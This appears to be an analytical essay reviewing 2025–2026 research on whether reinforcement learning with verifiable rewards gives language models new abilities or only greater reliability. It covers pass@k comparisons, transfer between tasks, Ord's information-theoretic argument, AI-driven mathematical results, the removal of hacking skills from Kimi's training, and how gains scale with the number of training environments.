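Researchers agree that RLVR raises scores but disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, the model will solve it within 256 attempts about 92% of the time. So pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@256 roughly measures what the model can do at all.

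In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the same models after RLVR on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts (k) grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

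A trained model can do better than its base model with one attempt per problem but worse with many. Suppose the base model solves one problem on 10% of attempts and another on 2%. After training, it always solves the first and never the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 6% to 50%, but its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Training has concentrated the model's attempts on an approach that usually works and dropped one that works occasionally.

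Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR stays within the limits of the base model. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, raised pass@k at every k they tried.

Lucky guesses can inflate the measure. Many of these studies use AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right answer within 256 tries about 23% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the base model had solved. They found at least one properly reasoned solution for 5 of 6 problems in AIME and 24 of 25 in an easier set. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing rarely passes a set of tests. Luck therefore seems unlikely to explain the result, though the AIME check was very small.

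A more serious objection is that the training was too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues responded in *ProRL* (2025) by training a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, with measures to keep its attempts varied. They reported first-attempt gains of about 15 percentage points in mathematics and 55 in logic puzzles, and found some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also found that accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when training continued for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau. But in the same study, the base model was tested on 29 school-level maths problems that a model had answered correctly only after reinforcement learning, and it solved all of them within 64 attempts.

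Zhang, Neubig and Yue found a way to reconcile such results. Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary model's pre-training data contained, so they pre-trained small models from scratch, using only artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then had the models practise problems of various lengths, and counted a solution only if every step was right, to rule out lucky guesses. On problems of 2 to 10 operations, practice raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as in the work of Yue and colleagues. Practice on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those and on longer problems by up to 42%. Practice on problems of 17 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed, was much less effective.

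Practice also depended on what the models had seen in pre-training. In a second experiment, the researchers put the same arithmetic into an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Practice failed when that setting made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data, but when it made up 1%, even with only the simplest problems, the models learned through practice to solve problems of up to 20 operations. The models were tiny and their training data artificial, so the percentages won't carry over to large models, but the experiment shows that practice can produce abilities that pre-training alone did not.

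Cai and colleagues got a similar result with ordinary models by having them study, before each round of practice, a stronger model's solutions to just 20 problems at or beyond the edge of their ability. Across five models and three benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. This is good evidence that a little help lets models learn from hard problems, but weaker evidence that a model can improve by itself, because the new ideas came from a stronger model, which the most advanced model would not have.

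*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) compared Qwen3-4B before and after RLVR on 120 AIME problems. RLVR raised pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%, but at 256 attempts the two models were about level, at 61.6% and 61.4%. In a second test, the base model wrote the solutions, except that the trained model chose the next token wherever the two models disagreed about which was most likely. They disagreed at only about 4% of positions, but using the trained model's choices there recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1.

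Some of those choices were surprisingly simple. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model also wrote "Wait" far more often before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at places chosen by a fixed rule cut its accuracy from 10% to 4.5%. Practice had evidently taught the model something about when to stop and check that the rule did not capture. With 256 attempts, the two models combined solved 67.5% of the problems, more than the trained model alone, but their lead over the base model was small enough to be chance.

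I think the evidence suggests that short runs of RLVR mostly improve reliability on problems that pre-training already covered well, but that practice can go further if the problems are just out of reach and the training is long or varied enough. Better reliability can also make long tasks feasible. If a proof needs 100 steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete it about once in 38,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it about once in three. The two models have the same ability as measured by pass@k with unlimited attempts, but only the second is of practical use to someone who needs the proof.

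### Practice and search in games and programs

The best-known example of practice without a teacher is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, starting with random moves. A neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. Before each move, a search program used those suggestions to look ahead, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to imitate the search's choices and predict the winner, which gave the next search a better starting point. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest.

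Games avoid most of the difficulties described so far. Even two random players sometimes reach checkmate, so a program can learn from its earliest games. If it plays against a copy of itself, its opponent is always at the right level, and the rules determine who won. Random typing will not produce a proof, so a language model has to get its first successes from pre-training, and its developers have to find problems of the right difficulty. Yue and colleagues suggest that the vast number of things a language model could write may be one reason RLVR has not shown the same inventiveness as game-playing programs.

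AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses search on problems outside games. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic grader runs and scores each version, and the best versions go back to the model to be changed further. Its results include a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the previous best method, from 1969, needed 49. Wei calls the system a clever form of guess-and-check, and gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones of equal size.

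As Wei points out, a system that adapts itself to one unsolved, valuable problem doesn't have to be useful on others, because one good answer is enough. Grading doesn't require an answer key either. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of problems chosen because nobody knew a solution but a program could check any proposed one. One is to find a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. A computer can check a proposed grid almost instantly.

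However, AlphaEvolve improves the answer without changing the language model, so the model is no better at the next problem. A developer would have to train the model on such results to make it more skilled. Premise 1 is about a model that gets better at a task, so successful search supports it only indirectly.

### The mathematics of 2026

The deepest results so far have come in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems and people relying heavily on them solved dozens of open problems within a few months. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November with the company's internal Claude models.

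The largest batch came from OpenAI, which released 722 papers on 372 open problems in early October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of these problems and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved about 6% of them. The release includes complete proofs, verified by the proof checker Lean, for 42% of the 372 problems. OpenAI has withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

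Very little of this work by OpenAI resembles AlphaEvolve's guess-and-check search. That kind of search most naturally finds counterexamples, since a single example is enough to disprove a claim. Only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, and most of the others were general proofs.

Most of these results did not take enormous amounts of computing either. OpenAI says that a single AI agent produced almost all of its results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues put the average at about three hours of ordinary computing per result, which they very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. One exception was a 199-page paper that took a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge's proof. OpenAI says that the paper did not come from the standard procedure.

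These results counter Ruthenis's complaint that reinforcement learning on mathematics had produced nothing conceptually new, at least if reinforcement learning deserves much of the credit for them. It probably deserves some, because mathematics is close to an ideal subject for RLVR, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of reinforcement learning as central to the reasoning models that companies have built since 2024. A model that works alone for three hours also has to notice its own mistakes and change course, and practice seems to improve that sort of behaviour.

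It is not known how much of the model's success came from practice on graded tasks. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of the results, notes that OpenAI used an unreleased internal model. OpenAI published the prompts and condensed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. Better pre-training, greater size or the hours the model had to work on each problem may also have contributed. A mathematician also worked with the models on the Riemann hypothesis.

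To separate these causes, a laboratory would have to give the version of the model from before reinforcement learning the same problems and the same computing time, much as Yue and colleagues did with school competitions. OpenAI's release includes no such comparison. If practice mainly brought out what the model had absorbed from centuries of written mathematics, the same method should achieve less in fields where people have written down less of what they know.

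## Measuring whether skill carries over to other tasks

Practising graded mathematics makes a model better at graded mathematics. The transfer reading of premise 3 requires this practice to also help with other tasks, including tasks with no grader.

### Computing the transfer ratio

To measure the transfer ratio, a researcher needs three scores on the same test. B is the model's score before practice, C is its score after practising something else, and D is its score after practising the tested task directly. Then

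transfer ratio = (C − B) / (D − B).

The ratio is negative if practising other tasks worsened performance on the tested task. It can exceed 1 if direct practice achieves little, for instance because the tested task has a poor grader.

The comparison is fair only if both runs start from the same model and get about the same amount of practice. Announcements of new models rarely allow this comparison, because they give the final score without a second run and often leave out what the model practised.

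The ratio is unreliable when direct practice adds little. An error of 1 point in C changes the ratio by 0.05 if direct practice adds 20 points, but by 0.5 if it adds only 2.

### Mathematics and conversation

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides all three scores. Every run in its main comparison started from the small model Qwen3-4B-Base and used 5,000 prompts and nearly identical settings. Only the source of the prompts and the type of reward varied.

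In one run the model practised competition maths problems, and a program compared its final answers with a key. In another it practised open-ended requests, such as one for affordable accommodation in Hong Kong, and a reward model scored the answers without a reference answer. The researchers then tested both versions on maths and conversation. In the conversation tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a language model judges each answer against one from a version of GPT-4.

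| Test | Before practice | After maths practice | After chat practice | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 0.45 (maths to chat) |
| Arena-Hard | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 0.71 (maths to chat) |
| MATH500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 0.93 (chat to maths) |
| AIME | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 0.61 (chat to maths) |

On AlpacaEval, for example, maths practice added 25.6 points and chat practice added 56.9, and 25.6 / 56.9 is 0.45.

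The result for MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, is the most surprising, because only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of the problems to 20.0% after chat practice and 19.6% after maths practice, so neater presentation doesn't explain the result. Yin and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on human preferences may have learned something about correctness. The ratio of 0.93 is imprecise, however. When the researchers repeated one of their other runs, its MATH500 score changed by 2 points, and a change of that size here could move the ratio as low as 0.68 or as high as 1.17.

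The maths and chat runs differ in both prompts and reward, so the researchers changed one at a time. When the reward model scored answers to the maths problems, the ratio on AlpacaEval was 0.53, only a little higher than with the answer key. When it scored answers to questions from the web on many subjects, the ratio rose to 0.76. Transfer to conversation was therefore greater when the training was more like conversation.

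More graded questions did not have the same effect. General-Reasoner, a model trained by another team on 230,000 questions from many subjects, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, barely more than the maths run, which used 5,000 problems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects training on a wider range of tasks to bring generalisation, as training on broader text did for the early language model GPT-2. The General-Reasoner result doesn't support this, but it is a weak test because all the training questions had short answers that a grader could check.

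### Learning a skill or learning to answer

Some of the transfer probably came from the model learning to finish its answers. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the original model's answers hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% after maths practice. Finishing answers helps in almost any conversation, but it is a very basic skill that a model can learn only once.

The programming scores raise the same doubt. Maths practice raised the model's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the maths problems included almost no programming. But after a single pass through the maths problems, the score was only 7.3%. Yin and colleagues attribute such early scores mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format. A larger model in the study, Qwen3-8B-Base, often wrote line breaks that Python could not read. Correcting them automatically raised its score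 on another programming test from 9.8% to 43.1% without any training.

A model that already follows instructions is a better guide to what a laboratory can expect. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with one, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Maths practice raised its AlpacaEval score from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat practice raised it to 35.1, so the ratio of the first gain to the second was 0.17. On Arena-Hard the ratio was 0.06. The ratios for Qwen3-8B-Base were higher, at 0.43 and 0.59, and fairly close to those of the smaller Qwen model.

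The Llama model comes from a different family, so its prior training may not be the only reason for the difference. It also gained only 3.2 points on MATH500 from maths practice, so it had little new skill to carry over. Still, its results make it risky to apply the ratios of 0.45 and 0.71 to the models that companies now train, which can already answer questions.

The chat version's lead also depends on the judge. On AlpacaEval, it shrank from 31 points to 13 when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the judge. Gemini did not judge the original model, so the exact ratio is unknown, but it can't be higher than 8.9 / 21.9, or 0.41. A reward model and a model judge may also favour similar answers. In that case, chat practice partly taught the model to produce answers the judge favours, which makes direct practice look better and transfer look worse. The chat version still led on Arena-Hard by 77.0 to 62.8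 after a correction for length and formatting, so these explain only a small part of its advantage.

These models were all small and gave single answers without extended reasoning, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether practising one task that takes several hours helps with another.

### Between mathematics and code

Transfer can be stronger in one direction than in the other. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to pick a correct solution to a problem from several proposed ones. They trained one version on maths solutions and another on computer programs.

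Before practice, the model picked a correct program for 34.72% of the programming problems. Maths practice raised this to 36.45% and code practice to 36.84%, so the ratio of the gain from maths practice to the gain from code practice was 0.82. On maths problems, the reverse ratio was 0.51 and 0.39 for two years of AIME, and −0.04 for another competition. The pattern was similar when stronger models wrote the proposed solutions. In one of these tests, the version that had practised only on maths was better at picking programs than the one that had practised on code.

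Toshniwal and colleagues offer two explanations for this result other than mathematics teaching more general reasoning. One is that tests for code are wrong more often than graders for maths, so code practice gives a weaker signal. The other is that comparing programs requires attention to more things, such as unusual inputs and running time. The code version also made only 8 attempts at each problem during training, compared with 16 for the maths version.

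These differences affect the ratios both from code to maths and from maths to code. Weak code practice teaches little that could carry over to maths. It also leaves maths practice with little to match, because direct practice added only 2.12 points on code. A ratio of 0.82 could mean that code environments aren't worth building, or equally that the existing ones need better graders.

### Taking hacking out of Kimi's training

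Developers can also look for transfer by leaving something out of training. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched as an online service in October 2026. It promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains".

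As this training grew, the model got better at exploiting flaws in software. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in mid-training and a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning. Mid-training comes between pre-training and reinforcement learning, and prepares a model for the tasks it will practise. Moonshot removed the security material and tasks from the public version's training. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that this version kept general coding skills.

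Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

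The released version therefore gained 47.7 of the 57.2 points over Kimi K3, or 83%, without the material that Moonshot removed. This suggests that exploiting software relies heavily on skills that other practice also builds, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why an attempt failed. It also suggests that removing the obvious training data is a weak way to remove a dangerous skill.

But the comparison shows only how much the security material added to the rest of the training, because the version without the cuts had practised everything. The 83% is not a transfer ratio, since Moonshot would have needed a version that had practised only hacking to calculate one. The size of the gain also depends partly on how much security material there was, and Maier notes that the launch post gives no details of the training data. If Moonshot removed only a small amount, losing 9.5 points might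 mean that direct practice was very effective.

Security work also overlaps with ordinary programming. A memory-handling mistake can be both a bug to fix and a way to break in, so a model that practises fixing such bugs is practising part of the removed skill. Kimi K3 had probably also read about security flaws in its pre-training text, and the later cuts could not undo that. Maier's comment that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose is hard to reconcile with the security tasks in its reinforcement learning.

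The scoring may also make the loss look small. The share of tasks that the model failed in all three attempts doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. If the attempts were independent, its chance of success on a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%, compared with 13% for Kimi K3. By that measure, the released version kept 72% of the improvement over Kimi K3. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, measured Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, a different hacking test. This result is independent evidence of the predecessor's ability, but it can't be used to separate the effect of the security material from the effect of the other training.

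### Ord's reason to expect narrow gains

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning on long tasks will produce narrower gains than pre-training did. He starts by counting bits of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

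In pre-training, the model learns from every token, or piece of text. If about 100,000 possible tokens were equally likely to come next, seeing the actual one would give the model about 16 bits of information. But most text is fairly predictable, so Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training. As a rough check, Ord assumes GPT-4 has about a trillion adjustable numbers, which can store about 30 trillion bits in total. It learned from about 10 trillion tokens, which again gives about 3 bits per token.

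In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score, the model gets at most one bit of information per attempt. The first version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and Ord guesses a million tokens for software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less than in pre-training, and at a million tokens it gets 3 million times less. Ord himself puts the reduction at roughly 1,000 to 1,000,000 times.

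The model gets a full bit only when it succeeds half the time. If its chance of success is p, the expected information is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A pass/fail result gives an average of 1 bit of information when the model's success rate is 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. A developer therefore gets less information from each attempt as a fairly reliable model becomes extremely reliable.

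This arithmetic doesn't show which skills will improve, so Ord adds a separate hypothesis that reinforcement learning teaches narrow tasks in great depth, while pre-training gives breadth. When DeepMind trained programs to play Atari video games, practice on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Its superhuman Go program could not play noughts and crosses. In pre-training, by contrast, a language model learns about fashion and Ming dynasty politics whether or not its developers care about either. Ord therefore expects that as reinforcement learning grows, there will be fewer surprising new abilities, and higher scores on the tasks developers target will be weaker evidence about a model's other abilities.

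The game-playing programs may be a poor guide to language models, because they learned from scratch and had no knowledge connecting one game to another. Pre-training gives a language model knowledge that connects different tasks, and practice can change how the model uses that knowledge in many subjects.

Ord accepts that several points could make the argument much weaker than it first appears. The bit counts are upper limits, and a model may learn less than that in either kind of training. A grader that gives partial credit can supply more than one bit. Some bits are also more useful than others, since it nearly always helps to know whether an attempt succeeded, but not to know the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

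In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, the maths run consisted of 60 rounds of 1,024 attempts, so the grader supplied at most 61,440 bits. That is less than 8 kilobytes, about the size of a 1,300-word text file. The run still raised the model's scores in programming and conversation, which the model had not practised. So a small amount of information can have broad effects, at least when it brings out abilities that a model already has.

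bogtog, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, describes how this could work. An attempt might involve 100 small decisions out of a possible 1,000, and its score makes all 100 slightly more or less likely. Suppose that the model often checks a result before using it, and that this tends to help on many different problems. Over thousands of attempts, training will reinforce the habit, while the effects of irrelevant decisions mostly cancel out. The commenter thinks that learning many small lessons across many contexts could favour generalisation.

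The practised problems have to be varied for this to produce general habits. If they all have the same form, a trick that works only on that form will get as much credit as a general habit.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) replies instead that the number of bits cannot be all that matters, because reinforcement learning can produce large gains in as few as ten training steps. Its proposed explanation is that every bit from reinforcement learning concerns success at the task, while most of the information in pre-training concerns wording that has little to do with success. As evidence, it notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides a signal on every token.

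This explains why practice works so quickly, but it doesn't suggest that the gains will spread. The post predicts, largely in agreement with Ord, that practice will have little effect on other tasks or make the model slightly worse at them. It also argues that pre-training only seems to generalise far because ordinary text covers so many tasks. If so, language models are as general as they are because their training text covered many tasks, and reinforcement learning would also have to cover many tasks to produce general ability. The Llama model's results fit this view fairly well, but the Qwen models' results don't, unless most of their gain in conversation came from learning to answer properly.

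### Two guesses about tasks without graders

For premise 3, the most important measure is how much skill carries over from tasks with graders to tasks without them. In a discussion on LessWrong, one participant guessed that less than 10% does, where 100% would mean that both kinds of task improved in proportion. Another guessed that practice on graded tasks needs 3 to 10 times as many samples as direct practice to produce the same improvement on a similar ungraded task. Their example was training a model on olympiad problems to make it better at judging which of two proofs is clearer.

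These guesses may disagree less than they seem to, because practice usually has diminishing returns. Suppose 1,000 direct examples of a task add 15 points to the score on it, and 10,000 add 20. If training on another task takes ten times as many examples to produce the same gain, 10,000 of those examples also add 15 points, and the transfer ratio is 15 / 20, or 0.75. If improvement were proportional to the amount of practice, the ratio would be 0.1.

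Yin and colleagues' data allow a rough test of these guesses, because correctness in conversation can't be checked automatically. Practice on 1,000 chat prompts raised the Qwen model's AlpacaEval score to 34.8, while 5,000 maths problems raised it only to 29.9. Maths practice would therefore need more than five times as many prompts to match chat practice, which fits the second guess, even though its transfer ratio was 0.45. The Llama model's ratios of 0.17 and 0.06 are closer to the first guess. The match is loose, because the first participant was comparing improvement on ungraded tasks with improvement on graded ones, not with the effect of direct practice.

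Neither participant could test the guesses on a leading commercial model, because laboratories do not publish full lists of their training environments. Someone else suggested Claude's improvement at Pokémon as an example of transfer. The first participant suspected that laboratories train on any high-profile benchmark. The reply was that, according to the public broadcast of Claude's games, Claude has never been trained on Pokémon. If so, the improvement came from other training, but how much direct practice would have added is still unknown.

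Another contributor suggested that different parts of a skill transfer to different degrees. Practice may teach a model habits that could help with many kinds of work, such as writing notes that don't confuse it later, or reading the documentation before writing code and running the tests afterwards. But the contributor expected the largest gains to come from things like rules of thumb for arranging functions in a program, which are of no use elsewhere. The participant who had guessed below 10% accepted that some habits carry over, but said that a year earlier people had expected far more to do so.

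### Whether every ability follows the same curve

Ord's hypothesis conflicts with a claim in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay on how AI is speeding up the company's own research. The essay calls a stall in progress unlikely, partly because every capability Anthropic can measure, including ones that are hard to define, has so far "followed the same curve". If abilities without clear graders improve as fast as those with them, either transfer is strong or developers are finding ways to train the ungraded abilities too.

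The essay gives several examples of such abilities. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In late 2025, many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code, but by the time of the essay they thought it was about as good. Anthropic also tested research judgement by collecting 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asking models what to do next. Its best model made a better suggestion than the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026.

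All three measures improved, but the claim that they followed the same curve is weakly supported. They have no common scale, because one is a success rate, one is staff opinion and one is a comparison with known mistakes. A Claude model judged both the programming tasks and the research suggestions. The research test covered only 129 moments, so each percentage in it has a margin of error of about 8 points.

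Ord's argument suggests a more basic doubt, because companies can most easily train for what they can measure. These three measures all concern programming and AI research, where Anthropic has good reason to concentrate its training, so Ord would also expect rapid improvement in all of them. Anthropic itself says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, and that nobody knows whether current training methods can close them.

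The two views imply different results on tasks that developers have had little reason to practise or measure. Anthropic could test this by choosing a few dozen such tasks, keeping them and anything similar out of training, and having people outside the company grade each new model's attempts. If Ord is right, scores on those tasks should fall further and further behind programming scores. Scores that kept pace would be much better evidence of transfer than anything in the essay.

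## Adding more tasks: cost, breadth and interference

A developer who can't count on transfer has to train the model on more tasks, without damaging the skills it already has or running out of money.

### Keeping old skills while adding new ones

In 2011 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed PowerPlay, a system that adds to its abilities one task at a time. At each step it looks for a new task together with a change to its own program. It keeps the pair only if the changed program solves the new task, which the old program could not, and still solves every earlier one. The system therefore can't lose skills, but if it retests everything after each addition, it needs about 200 million tests to reach 20,000 tasks. Schmidhuber suggested retesting only the tasks that use the changed part of the program. That helps less with an ordinary neural network, where most tasks share most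 of the adjustable numbers.

DeepMind's Atari programs had no such safeguard. In 2015 DeepMind published a single design that could learn 49 games, but trained a separate network for each. Besides having the difficulty with new games that Ord describes, a network that learned several games in turn tended to lose its ability to play the earlier ones.

This effect is called interference. Let g_A be the direction in which changing the network's numbers improves task A fastest, and g_B the same for task B. A small training step of size η on task B changes performance on A by about

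η (g_A · g_B).

The product g_A · g_B is positive when the two directions broadly agree, and practice on B then also helps with A, which is transfer. When they conflict, the product is negative and practice on B damages A. In joint training, the model practises both tasks in the same run, so each step follows the sum of the two directions. Performance on A then changes by about

η (|g_A|² + g_A · g_B).

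Suppose |g_A|² and |g_B|² are both 1 and the product is −0.4. Practising B alone makes A worse by 0.4 for every 1 that B gains. Practising both together improves each by 0.6. Joint training therefore slows progress on conflicting tasks without reversing it, unless one task's gradient is much larger than the other's. Atari games had this imbalance because some award points in ones and others in thousands. In 2018 DeepMind rescaled the scores so that each game had a similar influence, and a single network's median score across 57 games then exceeded the human level.

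Interference seems to be weaker in language models. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five text environments: an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. When the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on the shop and then on the crafting game, its shop score barely changed, from 86.5 to 86.3. Its crafting score reached 82.5, slightly higher than the 80.9 from training on crafting alone. Training on all five in turn worked about as well as training on them together, though performance on the household and search tasks declined somewhat in long sequences.

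In the same experiment, practice in one environment raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score there by 41 points on average, but its scores in the other four by only 3.4, a transfer ratio of about 0.08. The smaller model's ratio was 0.07. Transfer varied widely between pairs of environments. Search practice raised the larger model's shop score from 28.6 to 47.1, a ratio of 0.32, while grid-world practice lowered it from 28.6 to 10.3, a ratio of −0.32. The grid world lists the permitted actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model had come to depend on this list, which the shop does not provide.

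So the model kept its old skills reasonably well, but a habit it learned in one environment still did serious harm in another that it hadn't practised. Adding the shop to the training would probably have fixed that, but it would have meant training on one more environment. The test also covered only five environments, and the plan may need thousands.

### Amodei's comparison with GPT-2

Amodei expects developers to need far fewer environments than there are skills for models to learn. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Patel asked him why companies pay for environments that teach a model to use particular programs, such as the messaging service Slack, if models will soon learn such things on the job. Amodei replied that the goal is not to teach every skill, just as pre-training does not try to show a model every possible sentence.

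Amodei's evidence is the step from OpenAI's GPT-1 to GPT-2, which he saw first-hand. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of text, mostly fiction, and getting better at predicting fiction did little to improve its predictions of other text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of web pages and could do things nobody had trained it to do. For instance, given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, a crude form of statistical regression. He thinks reinforcement learning is broadening in the same way, from competition mathematics to programming and now to many other tasks.

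The comparison has two weaknesses. GPT-2 differed from GPT-1 in more than breadth, since it had more than ten times as many parameters and learned from much more text. The web also already existed when OpenAI needed it, whereas no comparable stock of environments exists, so developers have to build a broad range of them.

### More tasks or more environments

An experiment to test Amodei's claim has to vary the breadth of practice separately from its amount. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to add practice that developers often lump together: collecting more attempts at the same tasks, setting more tasks in the same environment, and building more environments. An environment here is a set of rules, shared by many tasks, that determines the available actions, their effects, what the model sees and what feedback it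 gets. For example, a new order in the same online shop is a new task, while a shop that reveals what is in stock only at the checkout is a new environment.

Adding more tasks of one kind can soon bring smaller gains. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on either 25,000 or 81,000 programming problems. Both runs levelled off early, and the extra 56,000 problems brought no proportional gain. The researchers then compared two runs of 20,000 artificial problems each. In one run, the model always had to write a program that fitted some examples. In the other, 5,000 problems were of that kind, and the rest were split equally among three more environments: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and finding an input that makes a test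 fail.

The mixed run did better on mathematics, which neither run had practised. On programming it was slightly worse with one attempt per problem but better with ten. This supports Amodei, but the experiment tested only one mixture, so it can't show whether the number of environments mattered or just the choice of these three. For instance, predicting a program's output takes careful step-by-step calculation, which may be unusually good preparation for mathematics.

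*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the number of tasks more directly. The team built 400 environments by hand, including sorting, sudoku and integration. Each can generate unlimited problems and makes them harder once the model gets 90% right. They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of these environments and tested them on 50 others. Every increase in the number of training environments improved every model's test results. A shortage of problems can't explain this, since even one environment supplies an unlimited number. However, the 50 test environments came from the same collection of puzzles, so they may have had much in common with the training ones.

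The most detailed measurements come from He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They define a loss as L = −log p, where p is the model's success rate on a separate set of tests, and fit

L = K D^(−α) + L∞.

D is the number of environments, tasks or attempts, K is a constant and L∞ is the loss that remains however much D grows. A larger exponent α means each increase in D helps more. The last column below follows from the exponents found for mathematics and programming.

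| What increases | Exponent α | Increase needed to halve the removable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 5.4 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 14 times |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 545 times |

Adding tasks barely helped when there were only a few environments. The three exponents ranked in the same order in all 21 combinations of model, subject and training method.

New environments help this much only if they differ substantially from the existing ones. In the software experiments by He and colleagues, replacing 64 variations of one codebase with eight variations of each of eight codebases raised success on unfamiliar codebases from 18.0% to 26.1%. Changing only the rules or tools around the same codebase helped about as much as adding tasks, with an exponent of 0.28, while adding new codebases, websites and apps had an exponent of 0.44. Changing only the content, such as the starting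 data, helped very little.

Spreading tasks across more environments helps only when each environment gets enough tasks. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026) trained 849 models on tasks in up to 64 artificial apps. Using eight apps worked best for a total of 64 to 512 tasks, while using all 64 worked best for 4,096 or more. These models learned by imitating a stronger model's successful attempts rather than by reinforcement learning, so the point at which more apps become better may differ for RLVR.

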